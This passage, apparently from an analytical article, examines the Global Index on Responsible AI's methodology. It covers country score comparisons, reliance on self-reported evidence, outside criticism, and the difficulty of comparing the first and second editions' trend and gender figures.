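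This makes some differences between countries hard to interpret. Adams and colleagues report that Japan and Slovenia had similar overall scores, but Japan scored fairly low on frameworks and high on actions, while Slovenia scored high on frameworks and much lower on actions. They see this as evidence of different paths to responsible AI, which is plausible, but the two countries' researchers may also have sorted similar evidence differently.

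In the second edition, the Kyrgyz Republic scored 51.64, ahead of South Korea at 47.69 and Singapore at 45.21. That order may be reasonable, because the index rewards policies that protect rights rather than technical strength. But nobody can put a margin of error on the ranking without a second researcher's answers for all three countries, which would show whether the gap was larger than the usual disagreement between two people.

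### Outside criticism

In a September 2025 Portulans Institute review of nine AI indexes, Puerta Pereira praises the Global Index's large research network but lists two limitations. The Global Index measures stated commitments and policies, "not actual AI deployment", and its scores depend on "available self-reported data".

The criticism about deployment is correct, and Adams and colleagues had already listed deployment among the things they did not measure. The second edition answers the criticism only in part, since evidence of implementation doesn't show how AI systems treat people.

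The index's evidence was partly self-reported. Governments did not fill in the questionnaire, and researchers could use evidence from universities and civil society groups, but much of the evidence on the two government pillars consisted of documents that governments had written about themselves. Researchers could more easily check whether a ministry had announced a programme than whether anyone had attended it.

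In a foreword to the 2024 report, the director general of the Paris Peace Forum, who had created an index before, calls all such methods "more akin to the famous sausage factory than any scientific protocol" but considers this one solid. The Forum gave the project an award in 2022. The first edition's country data are open, so outsiders can look for mistakes in individual answers. Finding evidence that a researcher missed is much harder, because somebody has to repeat the search.

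### Comparing the two editions

While preparing the second edition, the Global Center on AI Governance promised "time-series comparisons" in its *Open Call*, an advertisement for developers to rebuild the index's website. Such comparisons are difficult because both the countries and the questions changed. The total fell from 138 countries to 135, and the number in Africa from 41 to 39. If the countries that left had few frameworks, the average would rise even if no government had changed anything.

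The Center also reorganised the 19 thematic areas and added subjects such as AI's environmental effects. Even subjects covered in both editions may not be comparable. The first edition found national AI strategies in 39% of countries, while the second found "a national AI policy or equivalent framework" in 54%. Part of that rise could come from the broader wording. The Netherlands' fall from first to fifth in the rankings also doesn't show that its policies got worse, since the Center had changed what it was measuring.

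The press release does not explain how the Center made its trend figures comparable. It counts 306 new cases of a framework covering one of the index's topics, 203 in the Global South, which leaves 103 in the North. Dividing these by the average gains per country, 2.2 topics in the South and 2.9 in the North, gives about 92 and 36 countries, or 128 altogether. That total would make sense if the Center compared only countries that appeared in both editions, which would be the right method.

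The same explanation could account for a discrepancy in the gender figures. The Center reports 29 new countries with a framework on gender and AI. Added to the first edition's 24, that makes 53, but the second edition's total is 55. The other two could be countries that joined the index in the second edition and so had no earlier result to compare. Or the Center may have reclassified some of its 2024 answers, so the original 24 would no longer be the right baseline.
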